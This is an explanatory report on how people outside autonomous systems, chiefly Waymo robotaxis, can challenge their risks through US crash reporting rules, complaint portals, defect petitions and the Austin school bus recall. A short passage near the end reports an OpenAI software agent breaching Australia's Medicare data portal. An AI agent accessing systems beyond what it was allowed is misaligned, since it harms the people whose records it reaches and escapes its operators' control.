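# How People Outside an Autonomous System Can Challenge the Risks It Imposes

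## Who bears the risk and what it means to challenge it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person controlling each action, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a software agent (a program that carries out tasks online on a user's behalf). Its operator is the company that makes, deploys or runs it and is accountable for it to the regulator. Anyone else whom the system's mistakes could harm is a non-operator, or outsider, such as a passenger in the back seat, a cyclist in the next lane, a family living beside the depot, or a stranger whose website an agent takes offline.

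An outsider challenges a risk by asking someone with the power to act to explain it, reduce it, stop it or pay for it. Complaints to a regulator, objections to a permit and lawsuits all count, but even justified private complaints do not, because they reach nobody who can act. The disputes have gone furthest over robotaxis, which Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, define as motor vehicles without human drivers that paying customers can call on demand. The leading US operator is Waymo, a Google-owned company that was providing more than 400,000 trips a week when they wrote.

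On the morning of 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell in a crosswalk in Noe Valley, San Francisco, as a Waymo that had been waiting at the stop sign was starting into the intersection. Her father, Ben Fisher, ran forward with the stroller and put himself between the car and the child, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Fisher thinks his daughter could easily have died. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) also reports Waymo's account that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller out and that its sensors had detected the pedestrians.

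If a human had been driving, Fisher could have walked up to the window and asked what the driver saw. The car held only a passenger, who reported the incident to Waymo separately. Other reports went to the company, the police and 311, the city's non-emergency line, and the parents also contacted the offices of the mayor and a city supervisor. Waymo holds the car's sensor record, the evidence most likely to settle the disagreement. The event also has an entry in an international database, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), a short AI-generated text that reports no injuries. The people on the street lacked what designers call contestability, the ability of people affected by a system to dispute its conduct and get it changed.

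The people who support a robotaxi can be far away from it. When a Waymo struck a schoolchild in Santa Monica, California, earlier in 2026, a Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted 911, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

### Passengers, road users and neighbours

Passengers accept the operator's terms, pay for the ride and could have taken the bus instead. They have little choice once the ride begins, since they cannot take over the driving, but their contract at least means the operator knows who they are.

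Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have no contract with the operator of a self-driving car, and they can avoid the risk only by staying off the street. Their encounters with the car last seconds and they may never see it again, which makes evidence hard to gather. Someone whose account or website is damaged by a software agent is in much the same position.

Neighbours live or work beside the places a system operates from. They are continuously exposed to noise, light and traffic from a charging depot, or to flights over the garden if the operator delivers by drone. Beeping that would be trivial for one night adds up over a year. In Santa Monica, residents protesting against two charging stations began obstructing the cars, and the city got into a legal battle with Waymo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Neighbouring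 Culver City voted for rules on where and when operators may charge, store and clean their fleets. Unlike a pedestrian, a neighbour knows where the nuisance comes from and can document it every night.

One person can belong to all three groups in a day. Some harms also extend well beyond the road. Smith and Wansley expect people other than developers, operators and users to bear much of the burden, for example when vehicle sensors film people in public, or when robotaxis displace public transport that has to meet stricter accessibility rules.

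### Hansson's three parties

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) first assigns the people concerned one or more of three roles: risk-exposed, beneficiary and decision-maker. He then looks for troubling combinations of roles before weighing risks against benefits for each person.

Someone driving her own car on an empty road holds all three roles, since she decides to go, benefits from the trip, and bears the danger. With a robotaxi, different people hold them. The operator decides how the car drives, under licences from state agencies, and collects the fare. The passenger benefits and shares the danger but decides only whether to get in. The pedestrian only bears the danger. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to blockchain services, treats two combinations as ethically suspect: deciding and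 benefiting without matching exposure, and exposure without any benefit or say. A robotaxi operator can fit the first and a pedestrian at a crosswalk the second.

Hansson and Hermansson also drew up seven questions about how the parties relate to each other. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) applies them to nuclear power. Simplified and applied to a robotaxi, the questions are roughly as follows.

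| Hansson's question | Answer for a robotaxi |
|---|---|
| How far do the exposed benefit from the exposure? | Passengers get a ride. A pedestrian gains only if the car replaces a worse driver. |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Disputed. It depends on which streets and which road users carry the risk. |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | Yes, for instance by payment after a crash or by limits on where the cars go. |
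| How far do the exposed decide on the exposure? | Passengers do by getting in. Pedestrians and neighbours hardly do. |
| Do the exposed have all relevant information? | No. Operators keep much of it confidential. |
| Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes. A two-year-old is one. |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes, through fares. |

If every imposed risk required consent, nobody could drive down a street, because no motorist asks the residents first. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of hazardous virus experiments, quotes Hansson as proposing instead a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary traffic more or less meets this condition, since most people exposed to it also ride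 in cars or depend on deliveries. Whether robotaxis meet it depends on what pedestrians gain from them and whether pedestrians had any part in setting the terms.

The record on the second point is poor. In California, the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), not the city, decides whether a robotaxi service may expand into a new place. "We didn't even know when the robotaxis were coming," a San Diego councilmember told the Los Angeles Times. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner and opponent of car dependency, writes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo has redacted from its CPUC filings where trips start and end, where its cars stop away from the kerb, how long stoppages last and where the cars charge. Somebody who wants to show that robotaxis keep blocking a particular bike lane would need those entries. Operators must also file federal crash reports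 under a rule known as the Standing General Order, but the Los Angeles Times found the locations redacted in the ones it reviewed.

### Why a good average does not settle the matter

Risk analysts normally multiply how bad an event would be by how likely it is, then add up the results into a total that doesn't show who would be harmed. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the standard example of a 0.01% chance of a reactor meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which counts as one expected death.

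Goodall found the same arithmetic in a Google patent for an automated car that is stuck behind a truck and deciding whether to change lanes for a better view of the traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so it adds 1 to the penalty for changing lanes. Losing the information from one camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so it also adds 1. These numbers are only examples, and operators may use quite different ones, but someone at the company has to choose them, and the pedestrian has no part in that choice.

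A second patent describes an automated car driving between a large truck and a small car. The automated car shifts slightly towards the small car to reduce the total danger, because a collision with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without anyone's consent. Goodall thinks this may be legal but looks unfair, and that the public might accept it if operators explained how their software distributes the risk.

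Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider an extreme case in which automated driving halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. For example, a city with 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, would then have 50 deaths, including 40 pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. Pedestrians in that city would have every reason to object, and pointing out that total deaths had halved would not answer their objection.

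Koopman and Widen conclude that safety should mean satisfying a set of constraints, including low total risk and limits on harm to particular groups and on particular behaviours. A car that rolls through stop signs would fail even if a study showed that doing so reduced rear-end collisions. US regulators already tend toward this approach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which orders vehicle recalls, looks for a specific defect or behaviour behind a pattern of losses, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on risk. So Waymo could have a very good injury record and still recall more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had illegally passed stopped school buses.

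### The cost of delay

The record so far differs from the hypothetical. According to Waymo's running comparison of its cars with human drivers, pedestrians are among the people who gain most. Through June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For cyclists, the figures are 9 and 65. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, and 82% fewer with any injury, or 841 fewer, regardless of fault.

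An independent July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, summarised in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), also found fewer crashes. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. In San Francisco, the reduction in all crashes was only 35%, but inconsistent police reporting there may have distorted the count.

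If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, suspending its robotaxis would lead to more deaths and serious injuries. Using data through December 2025, when its fleet drove over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a month's suspension would lead to nearly four more of these crashes. The people hurt would mostly be outsiders too, and they could not file a complaint, because they would never know that a robotaxi might have prevented their injuries. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for driverless accidents may delay systems that would substantially reduce the risks.

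The comparison has limits. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It leaves out freeways, and none of the cities involved gets much snow. It counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it excludes the fall in Noe Valley and any blocked ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found fewer serious crashes, but also close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disrupted emergency responses.

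The estimate of prevented crashes also assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every mile. Hatlestad reports that over 18 months in California, nearly half of Waymo's 121 million miles had no passenger aboard. If half of all the miles would not have existed without Waymo, the human benchmark for injury crashes drops from 3.77 to about 1.89 per million miles. This assumption is harsh on Waymo, since taxis with drivers run empty too. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still about 64% lower, but the 841 avoided crashes shrink to about 330. These figures also cover only one company. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

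Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough separately, before it releases a version of the software, and does not present the comparison with ordinary drivers as proof that they are. An outsider who argues that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than ordinary drivers will probably lose on the evidence. Narrower objections hold up much better, such as that the cars do a particular dangerous thing at a particular crossing, or that the operator is hiding the data that would show whether they do.

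### Seven questions to ask of any route

Someone with a narrow objection needs somewhere to take it. The routes open to outsiders differ on seven points.

1. Who may start it? Anyone can send a complaint. A lawsuit needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular proceeding, and only a police officer can write a police notice.
2. What triggers it? It may take actual harm, a near miss (a dangerous event without contact), or just a risk that somebody expects. Fisher had a near miss, which leaves a court little to compensate.
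3. What evidence does it need? A photograph and a time may do. Some claims turn on sensor logs that only the operator holds.
4. Must anyone answer? A duty to respond is a legal obligation to decide on the challenge and give reasons, usually by a deadline. Without one, a complaint can sit in a file for good.
5. Can it stop or change the system? Compensation for one victim can leave the software as it was, whereas a recall or a permit condition can reach every car in the fleet.
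6. How long does it take? Operators revise their software constantly, and a ruling that arrives after three years may concern a version no longer on the road.
7. What does it cost the challenger? Legal fees are the obvious part. There are also the evenings spent collecting evidence, and in some proceedings the loss of privacy.

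## What operators must report, and what outsiders can learn from it

The main US rule requiring operators to hand over some of their records is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. Until then, the agency heard about crashes involving automated driving piecemeal, from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The current version, the third amendment, took effect on 16 June 2025.

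### Who reports, and how fast

NHTSA serves the order on individual companies. The service list in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes carmakers such as Honda and BMW, suppliers such as Bosch, and small developers of driving software. In May 2026 the list had 106 names, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A company NHTSA has not served has no duty to report, even if its cars are already on the road. Individuals have no duty to report and cannot file under the order. They can only use NHTSA's separate complaint form.

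A crash counts if it happened on a public road and the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the time it takes to pass control between software and a person, and for confusion over which of them is driving. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash just because the software handed over control two seconds before impact.

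The company must then report the crash within five calendar days of learning of it if anyone died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a "vulnerable road user". That term covers everyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and motorcyclists. Other crashes go into a monthly report if they caused property damage. If the damage will probably not exceed $1,000, the company reports the crash only if its car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the following month, so a crash the company learns of on 1 March need not reach NHTSA until 15 April.

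Before the third amendment, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), NHTSA defends the change by saying that companies had to keep staff on call at weekends and that the agency often took several days to follow up anyway. It adds that most companies contact the agency directly after a serious crash without waiting for the deadline.

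NHTSA expects 67 companies to file reports on about 5,425 automated-driving crashes a year, 2,810 of them within five days and 2,615 monthly. This is a forecast of paperwork and shouldn't be quoted as a count of crashes. From mid-June to the end of 2025, the agency received reports of only 517 alleged crashes, a rate of roughly 950 a year. Some of the gap may exist because NHTSA based its estimate partly on reports under earlier versions of the order, which had wider criteria, and because fleets will probably grow over the three years the estimate covers.

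The reports do lead to action. NHTSA says its exchanges with the reporting companies between June 2025 and July 2026 prompted seven recalls and contributed to seven formal investigations.

### Five invented incidents

NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A robotaxi that touches nothing is still involved in a crash if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. In each of the invented incidents below, the operator is on the list, the road is public and the system is engaged.

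| Incident | Federal report? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi stops a foot short of a cyclist, who is shaken but untouched. | No | The cyclist swerves and another car hits and injures him. The robotaxi's operator has five days if anyone alleges that its car contributed. |
| A robotaxi turning at walking pace bumps a pedestrian and bruises her hip. | Yes, within five days | The contact does no harm and nobody alleges any. It is then not a crash. |
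| An empty robotaxi scrapes a kerb and does $300 of damage to its own wheel. | Yes, monthly | The car needs a tow, which shortens the deadline to five days. |
| A driver reverses into a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage. | No | Damage above $1,000 means a monthly report. A hospital visit means five days. |
| A stationary robotaxi blocks an ambulance for four minutes and the patient dies. | No | The ambulance hits a parked car while squeezing past and does $2,000 of damage. That means a monthly report. |

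An operator must report a crash within five days if its vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, whether or not she goes to hospital. Harmless contact does not count as a crash, so the operator can read the order as requiring no report if the pedestrian walks away without saying anything, but it must report if she says that her hip hurts.

The blocked ambulance is the worst of the five outcomes, but the order leaves it out because there was no contact. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their cars getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances. It said a car unable to deal with them safely "is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison,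 said emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive a robotaxi away. NHTSA can learn very little from crash reports about how often cars obstruct these crews.

### How an outsider can start the clock

The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form about an incident that happened or allegedly happened, including media reports, customer reports, claims, demands and lawsuits. The company has notice as soon as somebody has alleged enough to meet the definition of a crash, even if it has not verified the facts.

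Suppose the robotaxi that bruised the pedestrian drives on, and nobody at the company thinks the contact is worth reporting. That evening she writes to tell the company when and where the car hit her and that she has a bruise. The company has five calendar days to file a report, even if it thinks she is wrong. The report has one field for the source of the information and another for the highest severity of injury alleged. If she goes to hospital a week later and tells the company, it must send NHTSA an update by the 15th of the following month.

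Her message has to allege a physical impact, so the parents in Noe Valley could not have used this route. The company does not have to reply or tell her that it has filed. NHTSA's web page on the scheme, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, adds that a company must pass on new information it receives but does not have to look for more. Still, an injured outsider can start a legal deadline with one letter, at no cost, which is rare in this field.

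The opening matters most where the company has no data of its own. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, pointed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system. Ford learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later when federal investigators called. Its data programme was not designed to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports regards the notice rule as a significant weakness because a manufacturer that does not collect crash data can say it had nothing to report. The group wants manufacturers to have a duty to identify and report crashes wherever they have the technical means to monitor their cars. Robotaxi operators normally record every trip in detail, so an outsider's letter to them is more useful for establishing that somebody alleges an injury than for revealing a crash.

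### What the public gets to see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as a spreadsheet. Each entry lists the company, the make and model, the month and year, the type of road, what the car hit, whether the police investigated, and a narrative of what happened. The agency removes the day of the month, the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, and any personal details.

A company may also claim that three fields are confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for), and the narrative. In the narrative, the company brackets the words it wants to withhold, and the public version shows a redaction notice in their place. The company must send NHTSA a letter justifying the claim, and the text stays secret until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim.

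A patient reader can still learn a fair amount from crash data. The Los Angeles Times counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 up to October, using data compiled by Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues. The Waymo was stationary in 82 of them and driving straight ahead in 65. Eleven involved a heavy truck and two involved a first responder's vehicle.

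The counts don't show why the 82 stationary cars were hit. All of them may have been waiting at red lights. Some may instead have stopped suddenly where no driver would expect it, which would make the robotaxi's behaviour part of the cause. The difference would show in the narrative field, which is where Consumer Reports most objects to redaction. It accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as confidential.

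NHTSA answered that federal law forbids it to release such material to anyone outside, including state governments. So a state transport department that wants to know why robotaxis keep crashing at one of its junctions gets the same redacted spreadsheet from NHTSA as everyone else. But the agency said it would keep reviewing the redactions to see whether it could release more.

### What NHTSA declined to add

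In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on keeping the order for another three years. It received 14, four of them from one man. Most were supportive but proposed changes, which the agency rejected in May.

NHTSA said it left out near misses because reporting events without physical impact would increase the burden on companies. By its own figures, that burden is small. It estimates that a report takes two hours and about $253 of staff time, so 10,000 near-miss reports a year would cost the whole industry about $2.5 million. NHTSA makes a better argument elsewhere in the same notice, where it says its definition of a crash is objective and spares companies subjective judgements. Contact is easy to establish, but whether a car that braked hard behind a cyclist had a near miss depends on where the line is drawn. With a fleet driving millions of miles a week, a loose definition would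 overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. However, a rule could set a measurable threshold for distance or braking force, which the agency did not discuss.

NHTSA also declined to collect mileage. It describes the order as an early-warning tool for finding defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage once an investigation is under way. The Los Angeles Times reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 18 crashes in California in 2026, far fewer than Waymo had in Los Angeles County alone. Without each company's mileage, outsiders cannot tell from these counts whose cars are safer.

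Third, NHTSA refused to have the reports independently verified. It argued that checking would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it does not rely on the companies alone because it compares their filings with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. The concern about delay is fair for first reports, but it does not rule out verifying a sample afterwards.

The duty to report lasts only three years from 24 April 2025, and NHTSA could amend or withdraw the order sooner. In late 2024, Donald Trump's transition team reportedly recommended repealing the requirement, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, but the agency kept it and loosened it. NHTSA plans to write the requirements into its regulations, which would make them harder to undo and give the public a formal chance to comment. At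 the end of July 2026 it was still developing the proposal. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a survey of the agency's autumn rulemaking, covers new proposals on tyres and vehicle lamps but none on crash reporting, so the proposal had probably not appeared by 19 November.

### California's additional reports

California collects more information. Companies testing automated vehicles there must send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a form within ten days of any collision that causes damage, injury or death, and the DMV posts the forms online. Operators carrying passengers also report every quarter to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), under the rules in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

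These rules cover some of the events that the federal order leaves out. Operators must list individual incidents, including citations and complaints, with their time and exact location, and must record whether a complaint concerned safety, lane blocking or something else. A pedestrian's complaint to the operator about a near miss should therefore appear in the CPUC's files, although the CPUC does not have to reply. Operators must also send the CPUC their unredacted federal reports of crashes that happened in passenger service, so the CPUC can read narratives that NHTSA may not share with it.

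The commission also requires reports of "stoppage events", which might include the blocked ambulance case. A stoppage event is a stop in which the car cannot proceed without help from a remote worker or someone on the street. If it lasts two minutes or more, the operator must report where it happened, how it ended and whether the car was blocking a bike lane, a crosswalk, a fire station or emergency crews with lights and sirens on. Stops of 30 seconds or more go into monthly totals for the whole fleet. The invented ambulance case, at four minutes, would qualify if a remote worker had to free the car, but not if the car drove off by itself.

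Operators wanted to report only cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand. Waymo and an industry association warned that the public might misread the data, but the commission called that worry premature. It also put off deciding which data operators could keep secret, which led to the redacted Waymo filings that Hatlestad describes.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

All of these rules depend on operators honestly reporting events that their own sensors recorded. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

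Cruise staff met federal and Californian officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to play it in full but poor internet connections had interfered, and that they had not described the dragging aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meetings.

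The company's first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to settlements of $112,500 with the CPUC and $1.5 million with NHTSA. It also admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. For comparison, the current order sets a maximum civil penalty of about $139 million for a related series of violations. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, and losing the permits had surely cost it far more than the fines.

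Giving Cruise notice of the crash would not have made its report complete, because Cruise already had notice and did file. The omission was in the narrative, where companies describe what happened after a crash, and it came to light because two agencies compared what they knew. That supports NHTSA's argument that company reports are only one source among several, but it also shows how much the discovery depended on having a second source. An injured person trapped under a car is in no position to film what happens. Cruise had also contacted NHTSA at once, as the agency now relies on companies to do after a serious crash. Under the present order, its first written report would not have been due until 7 October.

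### A software agent and a government portal

Nothing like the Standing General Order applies to software agents, because NHTSA regulates only motor vehicles and their equipment. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

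A reporting rule copied from those for road vehicles would not have covered this breach, because the breach had no physical impact. Lawmakers would need a different trigger, such as unauthorized access, and a list of the companies the rule covers. They also could not rely much on the public to report breaches. A pedestrian hit by a car can write to the operator that evening, but people whose health records sit in a government portal would ordinarily have no way of noticing an intrusion, so they could not send the letter that starts the operator's deadline.

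## Complaints and petitions to regulators

An outsider who gets no answer from the operator can write to the operator's regulators. Several have free online complaint forms that don't require a lawyer, but the agency doesn't have to act on a complaint. US law also offers a more demanding procedure, the defect petition, which requires NHTSA to make a decision and explain any refusal.

### The complaint forms

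NHTSA takes complaints about driverless cars through an automated vehicle form and a telephone hotline, and people can complain without owning the car or having ridden in it. California DMV's *Report an Autonomous Vehicle Incident or Safety Concern* links to the form and gives the hotline's number. NHTSA designed its ordinary complaint form with owners in mind. A version from about 2016, the *Safety Complaint Portable Form*, began with the make, model, year and 17-character identification number, which an owner can copy from the dashboard but an injured cyclist cannot. Owners normally report defects to NHTSA, but a robotaxi's owner is usually its operator, so passengers, bystanders and emergency crews have to report them instead.

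NVFC's *Help Improve Vehicle Safety with New NHTSA Reporting Form*, a notice from the US volunteer fire service, describes a dedicated form that lets firefighters, paramedics and 911 staff anonymously report problems they meet on duty, including problems with automated vehicles. An ambulance crew stuck behind a stationary robotaxi could use it even if the operator has no crash to report.

NHTSA publishes the complaints without personal details, and its defect investigators look for patterns in them. The agency has no duty to investigate a complaint or to tell anyone what it decided, but a handful of complaints can be enough to prompt an investigation. On 13 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of a child car seat after five reports that a magnetic chest clip had broken into pieces. The same day, it opened another into Honda engines that fail to restart, this one after 701 complaints.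 A shared cause can be harder to recognize in complaints about a robotaxi than in reports of broken clips. Five robotaxi complaints might describe a late stop, a blocked lane and three odd turns, and only someone who knew the software could tell whether they had one cause.

The California DMV has its own form for incidents and general feedback. The DMV does not promise a reply, but it has power over the operator because it licenses the vehicles. In 2023, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

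San Francisco takes reports about autonomous vehicles through its 311 service, on a page titled *Report autonomous vehicle feedback and incidents*. The city asks for the time and place, who was involved, the company or licence plate, and any photos or video. The person reporting gets a tracking number, which shows only that the report is on file. City staff review the reports for use in talks with operators and regulators, but the city acknowledges that it has no direct authority over the cars and refers people to the state. On an earlier version of the page, *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, the city wrote, "No immediate action will be taken on these reports." It now explains how it uses the reports, but it still doesn't offer a decision on them.

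### The Texas portal

Texas opened the newest of these routes in 2026. Since 28 May, Senate Bill 2807, a state law passed in 2025, has required companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to hold an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced the public complaint process on 2 June. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the department can amend, suspend, restrict or revoke an authorization, so in principle a complaint can affect a company's whole fleet.

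TxDMV has set a high threshold for using that power. It accepts complaints when a vehicle's operation endangers the public and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, and it warns that enforcement is "unlikely" in other cases (*What is the source of your complaint?*). The Texas Penal Code defines serious bodily injury as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes death, serious permanent disfigurement, or lasting loss of the use of a limb or organ. A pedestrian's bruised hip does not qualify, though she could argue that the same behaviour would probably seriously injure someone else. A robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour will rarely meet the test.

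The complaint must also give the time, date, location and something that identifies the vehicle, such as its licence plate, or the department may close the case. Most people will not have noted the plate of a car that drives away after a near miss.

Unusually, the portal lets anyone look up an operator's complaint history and number of registered vehicles, according to *How to file a robotaxi complaint in Texas*, an Off the Kuff blog post that quotes a news report. These figures give a rate of complaints per vehicle, but it is a crude measure because a taxi in central Austin has far more witnesses than a truck on an interstate. The blogger welcomed the portal but added, "I can't say I expect much from this". In the portal's first six months, there has been no widely reported case of a complaint leading the department to restrict an operator.

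The department also relies heavily on what operators tell it. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* reports that companies certify their own compliance with the conditions for authorization, including that their vehicles can obey traffic law. Outsiders' complaints are one of the few independent checks on these certifications, but the injury test excludes most of the minor violations that could show a certification is wrong.

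### Petitions that NHTSA must decide

Under 49 U.S.C. 30162, "any interested person" can file a defect petition asking NHTSA to begin the proceeding that can end in an order to recall a vehicle or a piece of equipment. The petitioner does not need to have owned the vehicle or been injured. The same section allows petitions for a new safety standard, so a parent could ask for a rule on how automated driving systems must behave around school buses.

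NHTSA's regulations (49 CFR Part 552) set out how to petition the agency. The petitioner writes to the head of the agency in English, puts the word "Petition" at the top, gives a name and address, and states the facts that make an order necessary. Staff then carry out a technical review using the petition and their own files, and may gather more information. They recommend granting the petition if there is a reasonable possibility that the agency would issue the requested order at the end of a full proceeding. NHTSA has 120 days from filing to grant or deny the petition. If it grants the petition, it must begin the proceeding promptly, though the proceeding may not lead to a recall. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

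A petitioner gets an answer that others can read and criticise, which none of the complaint forms offers. But the petition has to persuade engineers, and a pedestrian who saw a vehicle make one bad turn has little evidence to include unless she can find other incidents in the complaint database or the published crash reports.

The statute also sets no penalty for missing the 120-day deadline. NHTSA opened reviews of four petitions between 23 October and 19 November 2026, 60 to 132 days after receiving them. The petition that waited longest, about camshaft failures in Ford engines, reached the agency on 13 June, so the deadline had passed 12 days before the review officially began. Petitioners usually can't get a court to overturn a refusal either, because a federal appeals court held in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988) that judges could not review NHTSA's decision not to pursue a defect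 investigation.

None of those four petitions was about automated driving, but an earlier one was about driver assistance. In March 2019 the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, petitioned NHTSA about Nissan Rogues whose automatic emergency brakes allegedly came on with nothing in the way. NHTSA opened an investigation of more than half a million of the cars that September, about two months past the statutory deadline. A petition can therefore lead to an investigation of a fault in software that detects obstacles, at least where an organisation has collected many owners' accounts of it.

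In 2019, a member of the public petitioned NHTSA about Teslas that allegedly accelerated by themselves. The agency denied the petition in January 2021 and published its reasoning, which was that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal in every crash for which it had vehicle data. In a dispute over a robotaxi, vehicle data might instead help the petitioner, but an outsider can't know whether it will when she files.

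### How Austin's school buses caught Waymo

The fullest record of outsiders affecting a robotaxi's behaviour comes from the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas. Drivers there must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide what counts as a violation and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. The system was set up to catch human drivers, but the district can also cite robotaxis because they have registered owners.

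Federal investigators started before the district did. On 22 September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report, when it had recorded no complaints. The investigators reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing elsewhere.

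FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Atlanta case led Austin ISD to review its own footage. The district's bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymos. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the cameras had recorded 12 violations by late October, and on 29 October a district lawyer wrote to Waymo asking it to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines.

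Waymo later traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which it had deployed widely in mid-September. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains that the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car would stop correctly for a school bus, but a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses would then treat it as holding the bus up and make it drive on. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

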